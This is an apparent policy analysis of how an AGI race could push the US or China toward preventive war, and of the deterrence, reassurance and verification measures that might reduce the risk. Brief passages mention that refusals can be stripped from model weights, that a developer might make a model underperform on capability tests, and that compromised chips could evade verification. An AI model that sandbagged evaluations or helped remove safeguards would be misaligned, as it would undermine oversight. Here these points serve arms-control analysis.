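A change of opinion about a rival can matter as much as a change in technology, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lagging state would lose 100 if its rival exploited a monopoly on AGI. Its leaders see a 60 per cent chance of that happening and a 30 per cent chance that an attack would prevent it. The expected benefit of attacking is then 18 (100 × 0.6 × 0.3). If an attack would do the state 30 in harm even without any risk of nuclear war, the state does better to wait. If its leaders became certain that the rival would exploit the monopoly, and thought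 an attack had a 60 per cent chance of working, the expected benefit would rise to 60, which is 30 more than the harm. They would then attack even at some risk of nuclear war. If such a war would mean a loss of 1,000, they would accept a risk of up to 3 per cent.

### The leading state as the attacker

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They judged war unlikely, but more likely to result from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. The leading state may therefore be more likely to attack than the state that is behind.

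This is so even though the lagging state has more to lose, because a state that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do, while a lagging state that attacks beforehand is acting on a forecast. The leading state can also use its AGI in the attack, most obviously to break into the rival's computers, which would make the attack more likely to work and perhaps reduce the leading state's losses. In a commentary published by the legal research institute LawAI, Goldstein and Salib worry that a country with AGI might have an incentive to launch a war of conquest before its rivals develop it too.

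In the formula, the leading state might lose only 50 if its rival caught up, since it would still be a great power with its own AGI. If it saw a 60 per cent chance that the rival would exploit the change and an 80 per cent chance that an attack would work, attacking would have an expected benefit of 24. The attack would be worthwhile if AGI kept the expected losses from it down to 15. But a 1 per cent risk of a nuclear war, with losses of 1,000, would raise the expected losses to 25 and make waiting better. So the leading state has a motive for a preventive attack mainly if it thinks the other side cannot or will not respond with nuclear weapons.

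If the lagging state's leaders expect an attack on their AI programme, waiting to catch up becomes more dangerous, because they may be attacked just as they are about to succeed. They might try to hide their progress, which would make the leading state more suspicious. They might also prepare nuclear threats to protect their data centres. If the leading state did attack, perhaps with cyberweapons that also reached military networks, the lagging state's leaders would have to judge very quickly whether they were losing an AI project or their nuclear deterrent. The lagging state could therefore be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war that the leading state began.

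### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not attack to preserve its monopoly. According to a study released by the U.S. Department of Defense, Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who argued for preventive war. Gian Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea became widespread and influenced American planning after World War II. American leaders were often cryptic about it because of the national aversion to attacking first.

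Judged by the RAND variables, the United States also seems to have had practical reasons to hold back. In 1949 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953, so there seemed to be no immediate deadline. An attack might not have worked either. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon reported that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing it to surrender. War would also have been very damaging, because the committee thought the attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into western Europe. Many American officials also did not believe that war was inevitable. Their policy of containment was based on the idea that the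 Soviet system would mellow or break up if other countries stood firm for long enough.

A state with a monopoly on AGI would differ in two ways from the United States when only it had nuclear weapons. It could copy its software much faster than the United States could build bombs, so it might not have to wait years before an attack was practical. But its rival would probably already have nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union in 1948 could not have destroyed a single American city. The rival's weapons seem the more important difference, at least until the leading state believes it can disarm its rival. Weisiger also doubts that a monopoly would be worth so much, because nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons. Even a reliable nuclear monopoly might not win a state its everyday disputes.

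American restraint fits the RAND finding that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It can't test the relative finding, which compares two kinds of attack, because the United States made neither. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is more useful. Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal, was the only state in the Middle East thought to have nuclear weapons when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when it bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025. The clearest attack in a race for the *first* bomb is the sabotage of the Vemork heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943, but the Allies were already at war with Germany. Iran and Iraq were also at war when they bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and neither had nuclear weapons.

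In peacetime, preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly come from states that had nuclear weapons and wanted to deny them to others. This supports Burdette and Demelash. The pattern may only reflect strong states' greater ability to attack, but that ability is one reason to expect the leading state to be the attacker. The cases provide little evidence about attacks on nuclear-armed states.

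### Three exceptions, six paths

Katzke and Futerman sound much more worried than Burdette and Demelash. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence creates a significant risk of war between great powers unless one of three exceptions holds, and they doubt the United States could rely on any of them.

One exception is a rival that has not grasped what superintelligence could do. But such a rival would not be racing, so the United States would lose its main reason to race. Another exception is a project that the United States keeps secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because a foreign government could monitor the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. The last exception is a rival that thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. That requires a very close race, in which both sides put nearly everything into speed and neither has enough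 of a lead to be careful.

They also see a dilemma over espionage. An American project gains the United States little if China can steal the results, but China may turn to force if it can't. Security measures against spies could also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack would do more damage.

The exception for a rival that expects to win holds at least partly today, because Chinese models are only months behind. The RAND framework suggests other exceptions that Katzke and Futerman leave out. A rival could understand superintelligence perfectly, know about the project and expect to lose the race, but still not attack because an attack would probably fail, would bring unacceptable losses, or would be unnecessary if the winner left it alone. Katzke and Futerman show that people who believe the race is winner-takes-all should also fear a war, but their argument is less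 useful for estimating how likely that war is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similarly conditional claim, that states have an incentive for preventive war if they believe AGI provides a decisive advantage.

Rendall and colleagues find the arguments more evenly balanced. They doubt that leaders will take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, or that an attack could eliminate a rival's programme. But they also point out that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They conclude that the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict.

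During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. The missiles would have narrowed its lead without giving the Soviets a decisive advantage. The crisis shows that a leader may risk nuclear war over a shift in power, but Kennedy was defending a strong position, as Burdette and Demelash would expect.

In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues look beyond preventive war. RAND summarises the six ways in which they think AI could contribute to a major war:

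- AI gives a state such large military or economic advantages that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders attack because they fear that a rival will gain such advantages.
- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a conflict abroad to distract people from it.
- A military AI system does something that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control.
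- AI tools give leaders bad or very hawkish advice.

They think none of these is likely to cause a major war directly. Leaders usually manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for managing crises reduce the risk further.

These restraints work differently on each path to escalation. A state with better weapons, or one that can replace soldiers with drones, still cannot protect its cities from a nuclear-armed opponent, so aggression seems low-risk only until it threatens that opponent's vital interests. A state that fears a rival's future advantages also risks nuclear retaliation if it attacks, and it may doubt that the attack would work. Leaders whose countries are in upheaval have more urgent uses for their armies, and research on whether governments start wars to distract the public has produced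 mixed results. Human oversight offers some protection against accidents and bad advice because officials can question or ignore a machine's output, though they have less chance to do so when rushed.

Fear of a rival's future advantages is the lagging state's most direct motive for escalation, but the other paths can strengthen it. Leaders who already feared decline would be more likely to act if an AI adviser exaggerated the rival's progress, or if unrest at home made them want a success abroad. The article's reassurance is also about major wars, which nuclear deterrence discourages much more than it discourages sabotage or a dangerous crisis.

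### Where the estimates differ

Most of these works answer slightly different questions, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from that.

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burdette and Demelash | Will a race to AGI lead to preventive war? | Unlikely, but less so if a state is defending a monopoly |
| RAND | Will AI directly cause a major war by any of six paths? | Unlikely |
| Weisiger | Will AGI lead to preventive war if leaders understand its limits? | Unlikely |
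| Katzke and Futerman | Does a race risk war if superintelligence is decisive and rivals know it? | Yes, with three exceptions |
| Rendall and colleagues | Would a state fight to stop a rival's superintelligence? | Doubtful, but more likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly |
| Delaney | Will Chinese attacks set American AI back by at least six months? | About 42 per cent, if the United States tries to build superintelligence alone |

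Delaney's figure combines his first two estimates for MAIM, 70 and 60 per cent. It looks far higher than any figure from RAND, but it includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which might never lead to a war.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusions are also compatible with Burdette and Demelash's. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a lagging state's leaders come to believe that a rival's superintelligence will be decisive, and a 30 per cent chance of war if they do. Katzke and Futerman could reasonably call the 30 per cent chance a grave danger, while Burdette and Demelash call the overall chance of 3 per cent low.

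Delaney and Weisiger disagree about whether AGI would be decisive. Delaney thinks it probably would be if one country developed superintelligence alone. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike, whatever AI they have. If Weisiger is right, a well-informed lagging state has little reason to attack, and the danger comes from badly informed leaders.

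The other disagreement is about whether leaders could believe that an attack would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think they could. Burdette and Demelash say leaders would gamble only if they believed this, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with the other over AI research. Scepticism is more justified for missile strikes on a rival's territory, since nuclear-armed states have been very cautious about attacking each other's homelands. But leaders could plausibly expect a cyberattack to stay limited, because governments already carry out cyberattacks against each other without starting wars.

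### Whether leaders hold the necessary beliefs

In 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote him as evidence that the idea of a race has taken hold in Washington. But the slogan could just as well describe a contest over exports and economic growth, so it does not show that he expects AI to disarm China.

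Other American statements are more specific about military power. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Writing that December, Katzke and Futerman thought this view had not yet significantly influenced military policy, and that most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei does not make American policy, but he runs the company where METR found that progress had roughly doubled, so a Chinese analyst could easily treat his essay as a plan.

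Beijing's public position is different. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to put AI to work across industry, science and public services and sets targets for how widely people and businesses use it. A government that makes such a plan expects to gain from AI over many years. Xi also joined the Shenzhen statement against nuclear war in November 2026. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

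Specialists disagree about what Chinese officials think in private. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, an American breakthrough might take China by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American analysts are. Both could be right, since intelligence analysts may be alarmed while the leaders they report to are not. Delaney adds that spies can follow what a rival is building more easily than they can predict its effects.

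Public statements are weak evidence of whether a lagging state is likely to escalate. A leader who feared the country would soon be defenceless would have good reasons to hide it, because admitting weakness would invite pressure and might reveal plans for an attack. Unusual behaviour would be more informative, such as emergency spending on AI, a sudden dispersal of nuclear launchers or orders to stockpile fuel and food. A state could have ordinary reasons for any one of these, but such reasons would be less likely to explain several at once.

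Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders need to know if AI could transform the balance of power, but the RAND findings suggest that convincing them it could makes an attack more likely. Leaders who are not yet convinced could change their minds within a few years. For comparison, scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and by 1942 the United States was building a vast industry to make bombs with it. Delaney remarks that the doctrine of mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

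### Which kind of escalation

A leader who has decided that waiting is dangerous still has to choose what to do, and different conditions favour brinkmanship, conventional attack and nuclear first use.

The likelihood of each kind of escalation depends most on how much time leaders think they have. Brinkmanship raises the risk in steps, so it suits a leader who fears a loss of power that is still some way off and who can stop if the rival offers terms. A conventional attack on an AI programme would probably gain only months, so it makes more sense if leaders think those months will be decisive. A state would hurry into a territorial war if its army expected to lose its chance of victory soon. Nuclear first use becomes likely only when leaders think they have days or hours, because with more time they would have less drastic options.

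Each choice also suits a different situation. A nuclear threat is more likely to succeed if the rival can comply quickly and visibly. A conventional attack requires a target that the attacker can destroy or capture and that the rival cannot soon replace. Leaders would consider using nuclear weapons for a task that their conventional forces were failing to do, such as stopping an invasion.

If a rival's AI lead weakens a lagging state's nuclear deterrent, the state's leaders could become more cautious in peacetime but more likely to launch nuclear weapons once fighting has started. A state with nuclear forces that could survive a first strike can start a crisis or a conventional war with some confidence that its rival will not try to disarm it. A state with vulnerable forces has more reason to avoid a crisis, since putting them on alert might provoke the strike it fears. But if a crisis begins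 anyway, the same vulnerability gives it a reason to fire first or launch on warning.

Escalation also depends on how leaders expect the rival to respond. Leaders who choose brinkmanship must think the rival cares less about the dispute than they do. Delaney warns that the United States might dismiss a real Chinese threat as a bluff, because many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing. Leaders who launch a conventional attack must think the rival will not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Delaney ranks the attacks China might make on American AI by severity, from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes, to tactical nuclear weapons and high-altitude nuclear explosions. He thinks the least severe attacks are much more likely than the most severe. Leaders who use nuclear weapons first must think either that the rival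 is about to attack or that a few explosions will make it stop.

How far leaders will go depends partly on what they believe about their rival's aims. A threat is useful against a rival that might bargain, but force looks better against one they expect to exploit its lead whatever it promises. They could see nuclear war as the lesser evil only if the rival seemed determined to destroy the state or its rulers.

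The likelihood of escalation also depends on how well the state's peaceful alternatives are working. If the state is building warheads, digging tunnels or copying its rival's models, it may use brinkmanship to protect that work until it is finished. If the work is failing, leaders have more reason to attack. They would consider nuclear first use when nothing else could help in time.

Leaders are unlikely in peacetime to meet all the conditions for nuclear first use. In a war, they could meet several within hours, without changing their minds about AGI. A cyberattack that cut them off from their missile submarines could leave them with vulnerable forces, little time and good reason to think the worst of their rival.

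| Condition | Favours brinkmanship | Favours conventional attack | Favours nuclear first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the feared loss | Long enough to raise the risk in steps | Months to a few years, with delay likely to be decisive | Days or hours |
| Target or demand | Something the rival can concede quickly and visibly | A few sites that are hard to replace, or territory the army can still take | A task that conventional forces are failing to do |
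| The state's nuclear forces | Survivable | Survivable | Vulnerable, or already under attack |
| Expected response | The rival cares less and will back down | The rival will not use nuclear weapons | The rival is about to attack, or will stop after a few explosions |
| The rival's supposed aims | Limited and open to bargaining | Exploiting its lead whatever it promises | Destroying the state or its rulers |
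| Peaceful alternatives | Working, but in need of time or protection | Failing | None that could help in time |

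## How the incentive to escalate can be reduced

A leading state can try to prevent an attack on its AI programme by changing the lagging state's calculation. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the possible measures into three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. An attack is worthwhile if *q* × *e* × *L* > *K*, and each approach acts mainly on one part of this formula. Protection lowers *q*, the chance that an attack would prevent the shift in power. Threats raise *K*, what the lagging state expects to lose by attacking. Reassurance lowers *e*, the chance that the leading state would exploit its new power, while rewards also raise *K* by giving the lagging state something it would lose if it attacked.

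Suppose the lagging state would lose 100 if its rival exploited the shift, *e* and *q* are both 60 per cent, and the state would lose 30 by attacking. The expected benefit of an attack is 36, so the state attacks. Cutting either *q* or *e* to 40 per cent would reduce the benefit to 24 and make waiting better. Raising the loss from attacking to 40 would also make waiting better. However, a measure that improves one of these quantities often worsens another.

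### Protect and preempt

A state can protect its AI programme by hiding data centres, defending them against missiles, hardening buildings and software, or keeping spare sites, including some in allied countries. It pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone plans to attack. Mueller adds that security and duplication make research less efficient, which matters more to governments that place more value on reaching AGI first. In the United States, private companies own most of the sites and may resist the expense. Partial protection may also achieve little, because an attacker can strike whichever essential site is least defended.

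Preempting means attacking the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, for example by disabling the computers its hackers work from. A government that did this would itself be making a preventive attack and might start the war it hoped to avoid.

### Threaten and respond

Threatening retaliation costs less if a state already has the forces to carry it out. The United States maintains armed forces designed to fight China over other disputes, so it would need few new weapons to threaten a response to an attack on its data centres. Making the threat believable is harder. Leaders can publicly commit to retaliating or draw a red line, but a rival can also learn from a precise line how far it can safely go.

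Mueller mentions placing AI facilities near civilians as another method, since attacking the facilities would then seem more likely to lead to escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want data centres far from cities so that any attack stays limited. A government therefore has to choose between reducing the chance of an attack and limiting the deaths if one happens.

Forces that can punish an attack can usually start one too, so building more of them may increase both the harm an attacker would suffer and the lagging state's fear of its rival's intentions. Better ways of tracing attacks would make threats of punishment more effective against attackers who hope to stay hidden. Mueller sees no drawback to better tracing because it threatens only a state that has attacked.

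### Reassure and reward

Reassurance and rewards improve the future that the lagging state expects if it does not attack. Mueller's examples include joint research, exchanges of technology between American and Chinese companies, and openness about American aims. Even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders thought that America's allies would restrain the project. Rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well.

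Trade offers a recent example. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. Each government could withdraw its concession, which gave the other a reason to keep its own. But easing the controls did not guarantee sales. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* still described an impasse over selling the H200 to China. Sharing technology can also backfire by making the rival better able to attack.

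A state can easily announce reassurances, but they take time to work because its reputation changes slowly and other governments believe its actions over its words. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. The American government would give up almost nothing by following this advice, but it has less influence over expectations about AGI than AI companies do, and grand predictions help those companies attract investment.

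### Protection against reassurance

A leading state that buries its data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it may also confirm its rival's fear that it is preparing to dominate. For this reason, states would leave their projects fairly vulnerable under MAIM, a proposed balance based on mutual sabotage. But a rival that is still afraid is more likely to attack a vulnerable project.

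In the example above, suppose that hardening cut the attack's chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent but raised the expected chance of exploitation from 60 to 90 per cent. The expected benefit of attacking would still be 36. Vulnerability could also leave the benefit at 36, if it reduced the expected chance of exploitation to 40 per cent but raised the attack's chance of success to 90 per cent. Hardening reduces the incentive to attack only if it cuts the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the expected chance of exploitation.

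The formula leaves out timing, which matters because digging is slow and easy to see. If an attack would have a 60 per cent chance of success this year but only 20 per cent once the work was finished, the lagging state would have a reason to attack before then. Building protection into new sites before the AI looks threatening would reduce this danger.

Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because its AI industry is large, has spare capacity and belongs to several companies. He also thinks that many ways of making the industry more resilient avoid the dilemma, since they add little power to attack others. A backup data centre, for example, adds little such power, but a lagging state that fears the AI itself may still see any protection as removing its last chance to stop that AI. Spreading work among ordinary commercial sites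 would probably alarm the lagging state less than building a bunker, because companies have business reasons to spread their work.

#### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller base their "AGI Rideout" strategy on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy aims to get the country through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, however the race unfolds, and to keep as many options open as possible. It does not try to win the race or slow it down.

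Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, who makes a similar proposal, wants states to have the kind of confidence about AI that survivable nuclear forces gave them then. He also suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

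Rideout would be most stabilising if both sides could do it. A state would have less to fear from falling behind if it expected to be able to counter its rival's new weapons. If only the leading state could afford such defences, they might look like a shield for an attack, as missile defences do.

### Can a leading state promise restraint?

A leading state will be stronger when the time comes to keep its promises, so its rival has reason to doubt them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that a penalty for breaking such a promise may look large today but seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Another is that a government's intentions may change, or a more aggressive government may replace it.

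Their model shows how much the second difficulty matters. Suppose a preventive war would leave the lagging state 30 units worse off but certainly stop the shift in power, while being exploited would leave it 100 units worse off. The lagging state is then better off attacking if it believes there is more than a 30 per cent chance that a restrained government will become aggressive. A 10 per cent chance at each of four elections gives a 34 per cent chance overall, which is above that threshold.

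The promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

#### Making the promise costly

A state can try to show good intentions by doing something that a state with bad intentions would not. Suppose exploiting an AI lead would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would leave either worse off by 20.

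The government could sink a cost by spending something now that it can never recover. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 70 because it would also keep its chance to exploit the lead. The aggressive government would therefore match any amount the restrained one was willing to spend, so the spending wouldn't show which kind of government it was. Promising to spend in instalments, whatever happens later, fails for the same reason.

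A government ties its hands by arranging a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks the promise. A public pledge does this by putting the government's reputation at risk. In the example, a penalty above 50 would restrain even an aggressive government. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to its reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that had come to dominate them.

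A reducible cost is one that the government incurs up front and recovers by keeping its promise. It does not depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise, but what the government stands to recover must still be worth more to it than exploiting its lead.

#### Diplomacy, AI models and institutions

Regular talks give a rival some evidence of what the United States wants, and help American officials learn whether their assurances are working. But a government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean, and even sincere ones are weak evidence of how it would behave once it was dominant.

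The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave. If every American model reliably refused to help threaten another country's survival, the government could not use AI for that purpose. But developers cannot make models that reliable, and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would also need to know that there were no secret models. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the safeguards. Removing dangerous abilities has many of the same problems, since general scientific skill can be dangerous too.

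Changes to American institutions would be easier to make. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, though they might change once in power, and foreign governments might not notice their record. The government could set public procedures for altering a model's rules, and audit any model whose safeguards it had removed. These measures would make breaking a promise more awkward, but would only slightly increase the consequences. The government could also let more members of Congress see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, although special rules for such weapons might suggest that they were imminent.

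Congress could demand a say before the president launched a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The law on covert action also has exceptions that Patell and Guest think could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

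#### Escrow, shields and automatic punishment

Patell and Guest also consider three stronger mechanisms, which they call speculative.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable that the United States loses if it breaks its promise. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement would fail if the chips were worth too little compared with dominance, or if American forces could recapture them. It would also fail if the United States got the chips back on a fixed date, because it could wait until then to break its promise.

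Active shields are weapons that work only in defence. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The rival would have to verify that such weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody could remove the limits. A geographical limit depends only on the missile's location, but a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect the attack, and either side might try to fool it.

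Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return if a participant reported serious violations, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could cripple a country that had not attacked, and a rival might cause one deliberately. The United States could also build new systems outside the arrangement.

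Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today. They accept that a credible promise would be very difficult to make if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them. Their case is stronger when rivals are unsure. In the opening example, the lagging state attacks only if it sees more than a 50 per cent chance of exploitation. If it puts the chance at 55 per cent, several weak assurances together might be enough to prevent an attack, but if it puts the chance at 100 per cent, they would have to halve that estimate. The assurances would need to last only until the lagging state caught up or found another way to defend itself.

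### Guarantees built into AI chips

Verification would be easier if AI chips could report how they are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. The processor would produce statements about the chip's activity that a foreign government could check, while revealing less than a full inspection would.

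The processor could most easily verify quantities, such as the size of a model, the amount of training data and the total computation used. Limits on these would stop a country from getting far ahead just by using more chips. They would not stop progress in algorithms, so a country whose methods became four times as efficient could get four times as much from the same permitted computation. Verifying what a model can do is harder, because a developer might make it perform badly on the test. Verifying what a model is for is harder still, because a chip can barely detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

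Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that such chips might support. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep the leading state from getting too far ahead by limiting computation, sharing access to the best models, or giving states a veto over each other's chips. A sovereignty guarantee would let that state get ahead as long as it did not develop weapons that threatened other states' survival. Leading states would prefer the sovereignty guarantee because they could keep most of the benefits of AI. But nobody can list in advance every technology that might undermine a nuclear deterrent, so verification might eventually have to cover a country's entire research system. A lagging state might do better to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while it still had leverage.

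Some agreements would only require chips to report the computations they had run. Under others, the chips would block forbidden computations, and the participating states would have to jointly approve any change to the rules. The leading state then couldn't abandon its promise immediately. It could still make unrestricted chips, but this would take time and give other states a chance to react.

The system would depend on trust in the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply one processor for a device, which could lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine some finished devices in detail. If they checked one in 1,000, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. A spy might need just one compromised device to copy a powerful model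 out of the system. States would also have to account for the unrestricted chips they already had. The technology might take several years to develop, which could be too long if AI progress keeps speeding up.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese leaders have made more progress on a much narrower promise. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that in November 2024 the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the Biden administration had already prohibited using AI to get around launch procedures, while China had resisted a public declaration. The statement therefore changed China's public position more than American policy.

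Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the statement showed that major powers could agree on the subject. Before the Beijing summit, the paper suggested that Presidents Trump and Xi reaffirm the commitment and discuss a hotline for AI. China announced a dialogue on AI after the summit, but CSIS found no matching American announcement at the time.

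In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American announcement uses the term "Super Intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "AI", so the wording does not imply that the channel covers only superintelligence.

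After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without checking it is still involved. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

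Wider agreement has been harder to reach. Perry World House points out that governments have readily disavowed AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

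Human control makes an automated launch less likely, but it would not stop a frightened leader from choosing to escalate. A lagging state that fears an attack on its leaders may also find it hard to keep a promise of human control. The incident channel could do more to calm a crisis. If a warning radar failed, officials could ask their rival whether it had caused the failure, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

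### Does restraint hand over the lead?

A state that limits itself may fall behind a rival that does not. Governments already disagree about how far to accept common limits. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents' opposing positions in the same week as the Shenzhen agreement.

Patell and Guest reply that the restraint they propose limits what a country does with an AI lead, so it need not slow the country's research. The United States would give up the option of threatening its rivals' survival in return for a lower risk of a terrible war. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of trying to win a nuclear war. Mazarr's proposal includes continued investment in AI so that the United States does not fall decisively behind.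 Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) treats resilience and risk management as central to competing over AI. A country that can absorb accidents and attacks may still do well if it loses an early lead.

These replies work well for public promises, congressional oversight and backup data centres, but less well for limits on computation or on what models can do, because those limits could slow useful research. Patell and Guest also warn that a rival might use the threat of attack to demand further concessions. The objection is strong for the limits that could slow research most, unless the rival accepts them too and each side can check that the other is complying.

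The value of restraint also depends on how likely war is without it. If a war would do the leading state 1,000 units of harm, and restraint reduced its chance from 3 to 2 per cent, the benefit would be 10 units. That might justify a public promise and better protection, but probably not giving up a large share of the country's computing power. If restraint reduced the chance from 30 to 20 per cent, the benefit would be 100 units, and much greater sacrifices would be worthwhile.
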